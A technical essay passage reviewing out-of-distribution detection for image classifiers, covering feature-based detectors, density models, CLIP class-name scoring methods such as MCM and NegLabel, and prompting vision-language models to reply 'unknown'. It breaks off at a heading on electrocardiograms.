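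To estimate how often this happens with larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on features from two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from both known and foreign images, which a real detector can't do, and is then tested on held-out images. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets, and they count the remainder, 1 − AUROC, as error that no feature-based method can remove.

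Strictly, a linear classifier doesn't set such a limit. If foreign features formed a ring around the known ones, no straight boundary would separate the two, but distance from the centre would. Li and colleagues call the oracle a proxy for the best possible performance, so the "irreducible" error is better read as an estimate.

Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, largely because they also used features that didn't help. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the known and foreign features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. With only these directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. For the transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Choosing the number of directions this way slightly overstates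 the gain.

A simple calculation shows why irrelevant features do so much damage. Suppose that a network has d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among known images. Foreign images differ in only one of them, which is higher by 3 on average. A score based on that feature alone has an AUROC of Φ(3/√2), or 98%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations of all d features, which gives approximately

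AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / √(4d + 36)).

With 2,048 features, the AUROC is 54%. The foreign images have an average squared distance of 2,057 instead of 2,048, but chance variation between images has a standard deviation of about 64. If someone could narrow the features to 32, including the one that distinguishes the foreign images, the AUROC would be 76%.

Known images alone don't reveal which feature distinguishes foreign images from them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a version of this for normally distributed features. If Δ is the difference between the average foreign and known features, and both groups have covariance Σ, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends only on the length of Σ^(−1/2)Δ, not on its direction, so the detector can't exploit that direction.

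The best directions also vary between OOD sets. Directions that helped one of the transformers detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only known images, improved the transformers' detection of ImageNet-OOD barely or not at all.

### Ensembles, outliers and larger networks

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies, including adding MSP to the Mahalanobis distance after putting both on the same scale. This helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Known and unfamiliar images with overlapping features also have overlapping logits.

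They object to ensembles and Bayesian methods because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data grow. With unlimited photographs of the known classes, there would be no uncertainty left about the network's weights, but images from outside those classes would still exist. To demonstrate this, they trained a Bayesian last layer on top of a fixed ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, detection of unfamiliar images got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

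This argument is convincing for a linear layer on fixed features, where enough data determine every weight, but it seems weaker for ensembles of whole networks. Two networks can agree on every possible photograph of a known class and still disagree about a photograph of a centipede, so more data won't necessarily remove all their disagreement.

Outlier exposure again improved the detection of most sets of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, though not of MNIST digits. But it also made the network worse at classifying known images, and accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other collections or had been corrupted. A user who wants noisy cats labelled "cat" would therefore get better detection of centipedes but more misclassified cats.

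Another option is to add an "unseen" class to the classifier. Li and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Cups and skyscrapers are a tiny sample of everything that is neither a keyboard nor a porcupine, so this test probably understates what a broader collection could achieve. However, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) warns that a model needs to be much more complex to capture the diversity of a "none" class.

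Error falls as networks get larger, but slowly. With the largest network Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2, the oracle still had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best real detector did worse. Some of that 5% may come from faulty labels. The 2,597 ImageNet validation images without a fitting label could alone add up to about 2.6 percentage points to a flawless detector's error.

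### Why density models don't settle the matter

An alternative is to drop the labels and learn the density p(x) of the training images. Images with a low density would then count as unfamiliar. Models that learn this density are called generative models, as GPT-4o is, but they don't answer questions in text.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using an image's density to detect unfamiliar images can fail completely. They trained Glow, a model that computes this density exactly, on CIFAR-10 and reported the results in bits per dimension, which are lower when the density is higher. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, but photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 colour values in each image, this difference makes the density about 2^3,300 times higher for the house numbers.

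Glow trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than new pictures of clothing. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, behaved the same way on both pairs of datasets. Averaging the densities of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. The effect runs in only one direction, since Glow trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density than new pictures of house numbers.

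Part of the explanation is that house numbers vary less. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but those of house numbers are more tightly clustered around the average, where the density is high. To approximate the effect, Nalisnick and colleagues expanded the log density around the shared mean x₀:

E_foreign[log p] − E_known[log p] ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_foreign − Σ_known)].

The second derivative ∇² log p is negative near a peak, so the difference is positive when the foreign data have a smaller variance. In one dimension, a standard normal model has log density −x²/2 plus a constant. The average of −x²/2 is −0.5 for known data with variance 1, but −0.125 for foreign data with variance 0.25. The approximation also correctly predicts that making photographs greyer raises their density. However, it is crude, and the full calculation covers only a restricted version of Glow.

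Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offer a broader explanation. In high-dimensional data, the point of highest density can be far from where samples usually fall. If an image consisted of 3,072 independent standard normal values, the density would be highest at zero, but nearly all samples would lie about 55 units away. They therefore test whether an image's density is typical of known images, and flag the image if its density is unusually high or unusually low. The test detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases.

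Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on what one measures. In the same example, an image of zeros is highly atypical in its distance from zero but perfectly typical in its average value. Their more basic objection is that p(x) is only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is foreign are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] · P(OOD) / P(ID).

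Li and colleagues give an example in which known data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Ranking points by the exact density of known data gives an AUROC of about 86%, because −2 and 2 get the same score. Ranking them by the ratio of the two densities gives 92%. So a perfect density model can be a worse detector than a model that fits the known data badly but happens to rank points in the right order.

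They found the same conflict with real images. The Mahalanobis distance amounts to a density model in which each class is a normal distribution. As they moved this model's covariance matrix towards the identity, it fit ResNet-50's ImageNet features less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method and not merely a fix for density models. But it requires a stand-in for the distribution of unfamiliar images, and the method can fail if the stand-in is unsuitable. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that training with artificial outliers, made by perturbing known images, failed on certain OOD sets. They proposed a likelihood-ratio score that needs no outliers.

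More recent work applies density models to the features of pre-trained networks instead of to pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports results comparable to those of the best existing detectors without using labels for the known images, although the method performs poorly on features from convolutional networks. Density models can work as detectors, but how well they work depends on whether the features reflect the differences that matter to the user.

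### How much the argument proves

Li and colleagues show that on some shifts, detectors make errors that no choice of score can remove. Detectors can still be useful on the shifts that a particular user expects, because a score can separate the two groups well even if it doesn't measure what the user wants to know. EVA02-L with ViM, for example, accepted only 1.2% of iNaturalist's plants. The dog experiment is close to a worst case, because the network learned only three classes and the foreign animal closely resembles one of them.

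Balachandran measured how much the missing information worsens detection by comparing detectors fitted only to known data with a linear classifier also trained on labelled foreign examples. The gap in AUROC was 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, between 2 and 10 points on most near-OOD tests, which mainly used text and scanned documents, and 28.7 points for one difficult category of newsgroup posts. Balachandran reads these results as supporting Li and colleagues, but the results also suggest that the error is often small. The sample is limited. Balachandran also withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows as foreign data get closer to the known data, because the measure of closeness had been a detection score.

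A very low score can also come from a faulty test. On a set of scanned documents, one of Balachandran's detectors had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The class meant to be unfamiliar had been among the training classes, and its examples were still in the data that defined "normal". Retraining without that class raised the AUROC to 91.1%. Researchers should check for this mistake before concluding that a detector can't recognise some class.

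Theoretical work also distinguishes perfect detection from useful detection. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that error-free detection is impossible in general when the known and unfamiliar distributions overlap. Under a weaker definition of learnability, however, detection becomes learnable in several cases where it otherwise is not.

Researchers who study uncertainty disagree about whether to use OOD detection in their own evaluations. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) accepts the argument and does not use OOD detection to test epistemic uncertainty, because uncertainty about labels and unfamiliarity of the input need not rise together. *probly* (2026) still uses it as a standard test. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that mutual information, the measure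 of disagreement used for ensembles, was the best of their uncertainty measures for detecting foreign images. Mutual information is therefore a sensible choice for someone who already has an ensemble, but the result doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because the best uncertainty measure may still miss many foreign images.

### What information would help

The missing information can come from labels that the network was trained on but the user left off the detector's list of known classes. In another experiment, Balachandran used networks trained on all the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and removed some classes only from the detector's reference data. The better of two distance scores detected the removed classes with an AUROC of 81% to 100%. Those networks had learned to tell the removed classes from the rest, whereas the three-class ResNet-18 was never trained to tell a dog from a cat.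 Li and colleagues found a related effect among 54 ImageNet classifiers. Those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, were much better at detecting those images than the other classifiers, although their classification accuracy hardly differed.

Examples of dogs would help too, if the user knows that dogs are likely to turn up. But neither kind of information determines which differences should count. Li and colleagues describe a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A density model that tracks each breed could rate any dog as 100 times more foreign than any cat, even if the user only wants to reject animals that are neither dogs nor cats. The user has to specify the boundary, and listing class names is an easy way to do that if the model has learned what the names mean.

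Giving a detector extra information may only change where it fails. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors for models that match images with text, across 17 image domains. The Mahalanobis distance, which requires images of the known classes, had the lowest average error but failed badly on ImageNet. NegLabel, which also compares each image with many words besides the class names, had the best worst-case result but did badly on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

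## Scoring images by their match with class names

With CLIP, someone can build a detector from a list of class names, without collecting or labelling any images. CLIP has learned from far more images than the ten-class ResNet, and it also accepts words for things that are not on the list. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan tested how much large-scale pre-training and these extra words help detection in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

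"Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection" took vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. AUROC rose from about 85% for the best earlier method to above 96%, and to 98.7% with one example image of each CIFAR-10 class. These figures are now mostly of historical interest because pre-training on much larger collections has become routine. ImageNet-21K also contains many cats, ships and trucks, so the networks had already learned to tell apart things shown in the CIFAR-10 images, even though those images were outside the CIFAR-100 label set.

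For CLIP, Fort and colleagues used only the names of the foreign classes. CLIP compares the image with the known and foreign names together, and the detector rejects the image if too much of the match goes to the foreign names. The owner of the ten-class sorter could add "centipede" in this way. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places this in a large group of methods that have words for foreign classes but no images of them. This is a form of outlier exposure that uses words, and it has the same weakness, because the user has to guess what will turn up. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the classes it then had to detect, so their test shows how well the method works when the guess is exactly right.

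### From similarities to a score

For each class name k, the detector takes CLIP's vector t_k for the phrase with that name and its vector v for the photograph. It computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

s_k = v · t_k / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖).

The phrases can also describe conditions, such as "a damaged screw", which is how researchers use CLIP to look for manufacturing defects.

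The standard score is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues published in 2022. It normalises the similarities with a softmax and takes the largest result:

S(x) = max_k exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ).

This score is MSP with similarities in place of logits, and τ is a temperature like ODIN's. The table shows the calculation for three photographs and the class names cat, dog and truck.

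| Photograph | Similarities | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.30, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.358 | 1.000 |
| A centipede | 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.337 | 0.665 |
| A cat beside a dog | 0.30, 0.30, 0.18 | 0.346 | 0.500 |

The cat scores above the centipede at both temperatures, but only τ = 1 correctly places the photograph with two known animals above the centipede too. At τ = 0.01, a name whose similarity is 0.01 below the best gets 37% of the best name's weight, so the score depends mostly on the names that match almost as well as the best one. At τ = 1, the score depends on how far the best match is above the average match. A low score at τ = 0.01 can therefore reflect uncertainty about which label fits or about whether any label fits, as with the logit scores of trained classifiers.

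Scores at τ = 1 lie very close together. With a thousand class names, every score is near 0.001. This doesn't affect AUROC, but setting a threshold requires enough decimal places to tell the scores apart.

A match can also be weak because the class name fits many photographs, as "a pet" does, or because the image is unlike the model's training data, as a sketch of a cat may be. *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by learning the joint density of CLIP's image and text vectors from a reference collection. Its score for unfamiliar input is −log p(v, t), where v is the image vector and t is the vector of the best-matching class name. In selective prediction, the score beat an earlier density method in all ten combinations of five datasets and two encoders. Those tests concern wrong labels, so they are better evidence that the score catches mislabelled images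 than that it catches images belonging to none of the classes.

### Names for things that are not on the list

MCM can only divide an image among the names it has. An unfamiliar animal that looks rather like a cat and nothing like a dog or truck gets a high score, because no other name competes for it. NegLabel, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, adds thousands of competing names, called negative labels. The score is the share of the total that goes to the known names:

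S(x) = Σ_known exp(s_k / τ) / [Σ_known exp(s_k / τ) + Σ_negative exp(s_j / τ)].

If a negative label has a similarity of 0.29 to the centipede photograph and 0.19 to the cat photograph, then at τ = 0.01 the known names keep about 0.05% of the weight for the centipede and almost 100% for the cat. They also keep almost 100% for the photograph of a cat beside a dog, provided that its similarity to the negative label is no higher than 0.19, because the formula adds up the weights of all known names. A low temperature therefore does less harm here than in MCM.

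NegLabel takes its candidates from WordNet, a large database of English words, and selects those whose text vectors are least similar to the known class names. For ImageNet it uses 10,000 labels, enough to lower an image's score even when each one matches the image poorly. If each label's similarity to a photograph were 0.10 below that of the best-matching class name, the 10,000 together would have 0.45 times that name's weight and would lower the score to about 69%.

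Choosing dissimilar words excludes synonyms of the known classes, but it also excludes the names of similar classes. For the ten-class sorter, the selection would probably keep "centipede" but might reject "lynx" as too close to "cat". If so, the list would have no suitable alternative to "cat" for a photograph of a lynx.

A language model can supply those neighbours. EOE, another method from 2024, sends it requests such as "Give three categories that visually resemble a horse" and uses the answers as possible foreign classes. "Zebra" or "donkey" would be useful to the sorter's owner, but "pony" would make the sorter reject horses. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested such overlap in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, using collections of pets, food, birds and dogs as known data. Detection became much worse on all four when they added a name covering the whole collection,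 such as "a photo of a pet", to the foreign phrases.

LoCoOp, by Miyai, Yu and colleagues, uses images instead of extra names. It builds on prompt learning, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled images per class, while both of CLIP's encoders stay fixed. LoCoOp also divides those images into regions and treats the ones unrelated to the class, mostly background, as foreign. Training spreads the predictions for these regions as evenly as possible over the known names. Unlike EOE, LoCoOp needs photographs and a training run, but it does not need a language model to guess which foreign classes exist.

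*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares many such methods, though not EOE, with ImageNet-1K as the known, in-distribution (ID) data. The table gives AUROC in per cent for each OOD set and the average FPR95, calculated with ID as the positive class. SUN, like Places, is a collection of scenes.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
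|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 94.6 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 90.8 | 43.9 |
| LoCoOp | 96.9 | 95.1 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 28.7 |
| NegLabel | 99.5 | 95.5 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 94.2 | 25.4 |

NegLabel does slightly better than LoCoOp on average without any labelled photographs, but nearly all of its lead comes from iNaturalist. The out-of-distribution images in iNaturalist show plants, and few of ImageNet's thousand classes are plants. WordNet has many plant names, so the negative labels probably include good matches for these images, whereas a close-up of a striped surface is harder to match with a noun.

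### Why class names help, and how far

Lee and colleagues attribute the success of such methods to three properties of the space that CLIP's image and text vectors share. On average, a known image is more similar to its own class name than to any other known name. Its best match among the known names is also closer than a foreign image's best match. Finally, subtracting the similarity to a phrase for foreign things, such as "an unrelated object", further separates known and foreign images.

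The first property may well hold on average, but with far more exceptions than Lee and colleagues suggest. For CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, they report an average similarity of about 0.51 between ImageNet images and the right name, and 0.22 for the best-matching wrong name. They add that a wrong name matches better for only a small fraction of images. But this version of CLIP mislabels roughly a third of ImageNet's validation images, and for each of those a wrong name must have matched better.

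The formula for the third property is also weaker than the sentence above it. It states only that the difference between the two similarities is higher on average for known images than for foreign ones. The similarity to known names already has that property by itself, so the formula doesn't show that subtraction helps. The score plots are better evidence, because the known and foreign groups overlap less on all four OOD sets once MCM's denominator includes foreign phrases.

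Lee and colleagues then compare this extended version of MCM with image-only detectors built on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The table gives AUROC in per cent for two CLIP encoders and three of the image-only detectors. Several of the paper's averages for the image-only detectors don't match the individual results, so the means here are recalculated from those results.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Mean |
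|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MSP | 87.8 | 79.7 | 80.4 | 78.6 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-50, largest logit | 91.9 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| ViT-B/16, energy | 87.2 | 82.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 82.8 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 encoder | 95.3 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 encoder | 95.5 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 92.6 |

CLIP leads by nine points on Places but by only one to three on Textures, which fits the idea that it recognises foreign things by their meaning. From these results, Lee and colleagues conclude that models with text outperform image-only ones. The formal version of their claim, where D stands for detection performance, is

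D(image and text) ≥ min{D(image only), D(text only)}.

A detector that receives only text never sees the photograph, so it can't do better than chance. The minimum on the right-hand side is therefore chance performance, and the inequality only means that CLIP does at least as well as guessing. To match the claim in the accompanying prose, the inequality would need a maximum instead of a minimum.

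The stronger claim also depends on the choice of detectors and images. Lee and colleagues used four scores computed from logits and left out ReAct, ASH and SCALE. On ImageNet's near-OOD sets, Hu and colleagues list an AUROC of 60.1% for MCM and 75.2% for NegLabel, compared with 81.4% for SCALE and 82.2% for ASH with AugMix. A conventional ResNet-50 is thus better than either CLIP method at rejecting images that resemble known classes. MCM's result is not far above chance, perhaps because a near-OOD image usually matches at least one of the thousand class names well.

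### Noise, wording and the choice of encoder

Lee and colleagues found that CLIP's detection is affected less by poor image quality than by changes in wording. They added several kinds of noise and blur, and for most of them AUROC stayed stable or fell gradually, though salt-and-pepper noise did more damage. But they corrupted both the known and the foreign test images, so a stable AUROC doesn't mean that a threshold set on clean photographs would still accept noisy images of known classes.

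To test the effect of wording, they replaced the phrases for known classes with synonyms and paraphrases. AUROC tended to fall further the more the new text vectors differed from the old ones, with a correlation of about −0.42. Distance between the vectors explains only about 18% of the variation in the change in AUROC, so a user can't use it to predict which paraphrases will do harm. Some synonyms also change which objects count as known. "Automobile" and "car" are nearly equivalent, but "vehicle" also includes trucks.

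The length and vocabulary of the foreign phrases mattered too. Results for iNaturalist were best with moderately complex phrases, while longer ones could lower the results for Textures. Lee and colleagues claim that detection is vulnerable to typing errors and hostile edits, but they acknowledge that these experiments don't test direct attacks. They also don't say how much noise in an image is equivalent to a given change in wording, so the contrast between the two is more a plausible impression than a measurement. Someone using CLIP should still try several phrasings on validation images and then keep the chosen one fixed.

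Results also depend on the encoder. CLIP's average AUROC rose from 92.6% to 93.4% with a larger image encoder, ViT-L/14. ALIGN, a similar model from Google, reached 99.0% on iNaturalist but only 82.1% on Textures. Two versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, averaged about 91%.

Newer contrastive models are not necessarily better detectors. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found that MCM had a notably higher FPR95 with SigLIP 2 than with CLIP. SigLIP 2's softmax outputs were consistently flat, so the best-matching class name hardly stood out. They also computed MCM from the intermediate layers of each encoder and averaged the scores of several layers. For CLIP with ViT-B/16, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, but raised FPR95 on SUN from 37.4% to 45.6%. SigLIP 2 and another recent model, Perception Encoder,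 improved less reliably.

The method chooses layers using unlabelled in-distribution images. For each combination of layers, it sorts the averaged scores into bins, then selects the combination with the lowest entropy, meaning the scores are most concentrated. This requires no out-of-distribution images, but it is only a rule of thumb, because a combination that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy and detect nothing.

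### The gap between text and images

CLIP puts images and text in one space, but earlier studies found that the two kinds of vector remain clearly apart. Hu and colleagues argue that a class name's vector is therefore a poor stand-in for the class. They compare it with the vector that training on labelled images would produce, which they call the optimal visual prototype. Up to its length, this is

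w_y ∝ Σ_(i in y) (1 − π_iy) z_i − Σ_(i not in y) π_iy z_i,

where z_i is the vector of image i and π_iy is the probability that the trained prototypes give it for class y. Images of the class pull the prototype towards themselves, especially if it fits them badly. Images of other classes push it away if they are easily confused with this one.

The prototype is a weighted sum of image vectors, so it lies in their span, the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. The text vector r may lie partly outside it. If Pr is the part inside and all vectors have length one, then

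‖r − w_y‖² ≥ 2(1 − ‖Pr‖).

For example, if Pr has length 0.8, the squared distance is at least 0.4. Hu and colleagues conclude that the gap is structural and that better prompts alone can't remove it.

The theorem supports this only in part. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, CLIP's vectors have 512 components, so any 512 linearly independent image vectors span the whole space. Pr then equals r, and the lower bound is zero. ImageNet has far more than 512 images, so the bound may be zero in the case that Hu and colleagues tested. Any part of r outside the span is orthogonal to every image vector in it and adds nothing to the similarities. The distance between a name and its prototype can therefore be large without causing any detection errors.

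The practical case for learning prototypes from images is stronger. The method starts with the vectors of the known names and NegLabel's 10,000 negative labels, and computes the NegLabel score for each test image. If the score is at least 0.95, the method treats the image as known and adjusts the known prototypes to fit it better. If the score is at most 0.05, it adjusts the negative prototypes instead. It ignores images with scores in between when adjusting prototypes. The detection score uses NegLabel's formula with the adjusted prototypes.

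On the four OOD sets in the earlier ImageNet table, this gave an average AUROC of 97.8% and an FPR95 of 12.8%. Hu and colleagues call this the state of the art, and it is the best result in their comparison. DNM and InfoOOD, also from 2026, had AUROCs of 94.5% and 95.1% and FPR95s of 22.3% and 21.2%. CSP, from 2024, did better than both, with 95.8% and 17.5%. The next table gives AUROC in per cent on the OpenOOD benchmarks. AdaNeg, also from 2024, adapts only the negative prototypes to the test images, and its scores in the table are combined with NegLabel's. The last row gives the best result Hu and colleagues list in each column for a trained classifier.

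| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 91.9 | 95.5 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 60.1 | 84.8 |
| NegLabel | 94.6 | 98.4 | 70.6 | 89.7 | 75.2 | 94.9 |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 94.8 | 99.3 | 84.6 | 95.3 | 76.7 | 96.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | 95.7 | 99.8 | 89.4 | 96.9 | 85.8 | 97.7 |
| Best trained classifier | 94.9 | 98.2 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 96.5 |

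Negative labels alone did not improve detection on CIFAR-100's near-OOD images, which is expected if the selection removes the names of neighbouring classes. Learning from the test images helped most on those images and on ImageNet's near-OOD sets.

It is less clear that closing the gap between text and images caused the improvement. On the four ImageNet OOD sets, the new method gained 3.5 points over NegLabel, and AdaNeg gained 2.4 while keeping the text vectors as its reference points. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that adjusts only the known prototypes and uses no negative labels. It improved on MCM by just 1.3 points and did worse than MCM on Places. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about what the foreign images look like.

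Although the method uses no labels, it learns from foreign images in the same collection it is tested on, which gives it information the other detectors don't have. The order of the images hardly matters, since FPR95 was 13.3% when all the known images came first and 13.8% when all the foreign ones did. But the experiments don't vary the share of foreign images. If only one upload in a hundred is foreign, the negative prototypes will be based on few examples, and mistakes among the confident scores could outnumber those examples.

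### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

Papers call MCM and NegLabel "zero-shot" because they use no ID training images, whereas a ResNet trains on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs. But CLIP, the model behind both methods, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, which certainly included many of the ID classes and probably many of the OOD ones. CLIP also receives the class names as words, while a ResNet has only a numbered output for each class.

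The difference is smaller when the methods use the same encoder. On the four ImageNet OOD sets, Hu and colleagues report average AUROCs of 91.5% for the energy score and 91.0% for nearest neighbours, both with a CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder and training on ImageNet. MCM reached 90.8% and NegLabel 94.2%. Matching images with the known class names alone therefore worked about as well as training on labelled images, and the advantage of text came from NegLabel's extra names.

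Lee and colleagues measured only 82.8% for the energy score on a ViT-B/16 without CLIP pre-training. The difference of almost nine points suggests that pre-training accounts for more of CLIP's lead over ordinary classifiers than the use of text does, though the comparison is rough because the two papers may have trained their networks differently. Heavily pre-trained classifiers can also outperform CLIP on near-OOD images. On NINCO, EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ reached 96.7%, against 88.0% for Hu and colleagues' method, which used a much smaller encoder. EVA02-L also had the advantage of training on labelled ImageNet-21K images.

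The fair comparison depends on what data the user has. Someone who has class names but no photographs can't train a classifier, so the zero-shot results are the relevant ones. For someone with thousands of labelled photographs, the fair comparison is between NegLabel and a classifier built on the same pre-trained encoder, not a ResNet trained from scratch.

NegLabel takes its candidate negative labels from WordNet, which is also the source of ImageNet's categories. The candidates therefore include the names of the foreign classes in SSB-hard, and only the selection by similarity can keep those names out of the final negative labels. Researchers should report how many of the foreign classes in the test are named among the negative labels. A factory that wants to reject parts known only by a serial number will have no such names to use.

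## Asking a generative model to reject what it cannot classify

With a generative model, the user doesn't need to name any foreign classes. For the ten-class sorter, the user lists the ten known classes in the prompt and asks for the label "unknown" if the image shows none of them. The model replies in text, and a program reads the label from the reply. Wang and Nalisnick asked for the reasoning on one line and the answer on the next, so the program can ignore the reasoning, which may mention several classes. The program also has to recognise other wordings of a rejection, such as "none of the given classes apply", and needs a rule for labels that are not on the list.

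A model told only to choose a class may guess wrongly or name a class that was not offered. When Wang and Nalisnick showed several models a cat hidden by heavy noise and asked for a CIFAR-10 class, the replies included "dog", "automobile" and "person", which was not on the list. Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini replied that no class applied. When the prompt told the models to answer "unknown" for images they found ambiguous and could not classify confidently, all of them did.

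Wang and Nalisnick blame the invented labels on the models' tendency to follow instructions strictly. A model told to pick a class can comply only by naming one. The added sentence makes "unknown" an acceptable answer, though it contains no information about the picture.

Measurements inside a model support this explanation. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about photographs, half of which were unanswerable from the image. One direction in the model's internal features separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 90%, even when the prompt only asked for an answer. Yet the model chose correctly between answering and declining only 57% of the time, so the information in its features had little effect on its replies.

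The wording of the added sentence also determines what "unknown" means. In their test with foreign images, Wang and Nalisnick reserve it for pictures outside the ten classes. In their test with corrupted images, they tell the model that every picture belongs to one of the classes and allow "unknown" only for ambiguous ones. A user who wants the sorter to reject both centipedes and unrecognisable cats has to mention both, and needs a different word for each to tell them apart.

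### CIFAR-10 classes against other photographs

For the test with foreign images, Wang and Nalisnick used 3,000 photographs from ImageNet. Of these, 1,800 came from classes that fit a CIFAR-10 class name, such as Siamese cats for "cat" and pickups for "truck", and 1,200 showed other things. The table treats foreign images as the positive class. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

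| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Known images rejected, of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.991 | 0.718 | 0.833 | 8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.848 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.993 | 0.782 | 0.875 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.974 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.981 | 29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 44 |

None of the models rejected many known images. The weaker ones failed by accepting foreign images. Llama 3.2, for example, gave one of the ten labels to about 338 of the 1,200 foreign images. GPT-4o-mini accepted 97.6% of the known images and only 2.6% of the foreign ones, a very good result given that all the images come from the same collection.

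It is unclear how much better this is than an older method, because the paper's main text includes no test of a classical detector on these images. An ordinary ResNet could be tested on the same photographs, with its threshold set to accept 97.6% of the known images, even though Wang and Nalisnick argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods are impractical for such large models.

The test also doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so a cat labelled "dog" counts as a success. It contains no known images of deer or horses, because Wang and Nalisnick found no exact match for them in ImageNet. But ImageNet does have a class for sorrel horses, and if any of these were among the 1,200 foreign images, a model that correctly answered "horse" would have been marked wrong.

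Some models' recall depended heavily on the form of the answer. Wang and Nalisnick compared their usual prompt with two others, in which they asked the model for only the label or for a caption first.

| Model | Recall, label only | Recall, reasoning first | Recall, caption first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.492 | 0.718 | 0.897 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.215 | 0.757 | 0.917 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.549 | 0.782 | 0.725 |
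| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.837 | 0.967 | 0.972 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

Precision was at least 0.96 in every case. A caption such as "a centipede on a leaf" puts the animal's name into the text, where the model can compare it with the list. Qwen 2 7B seems to depend on the caption, while the two strongest models do equally well without it. If only the label-only prompt had been tested, Qwen 2 7B would have appeared to miss almost four fifths of foreign images.

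### Electrocardiograms against random lines

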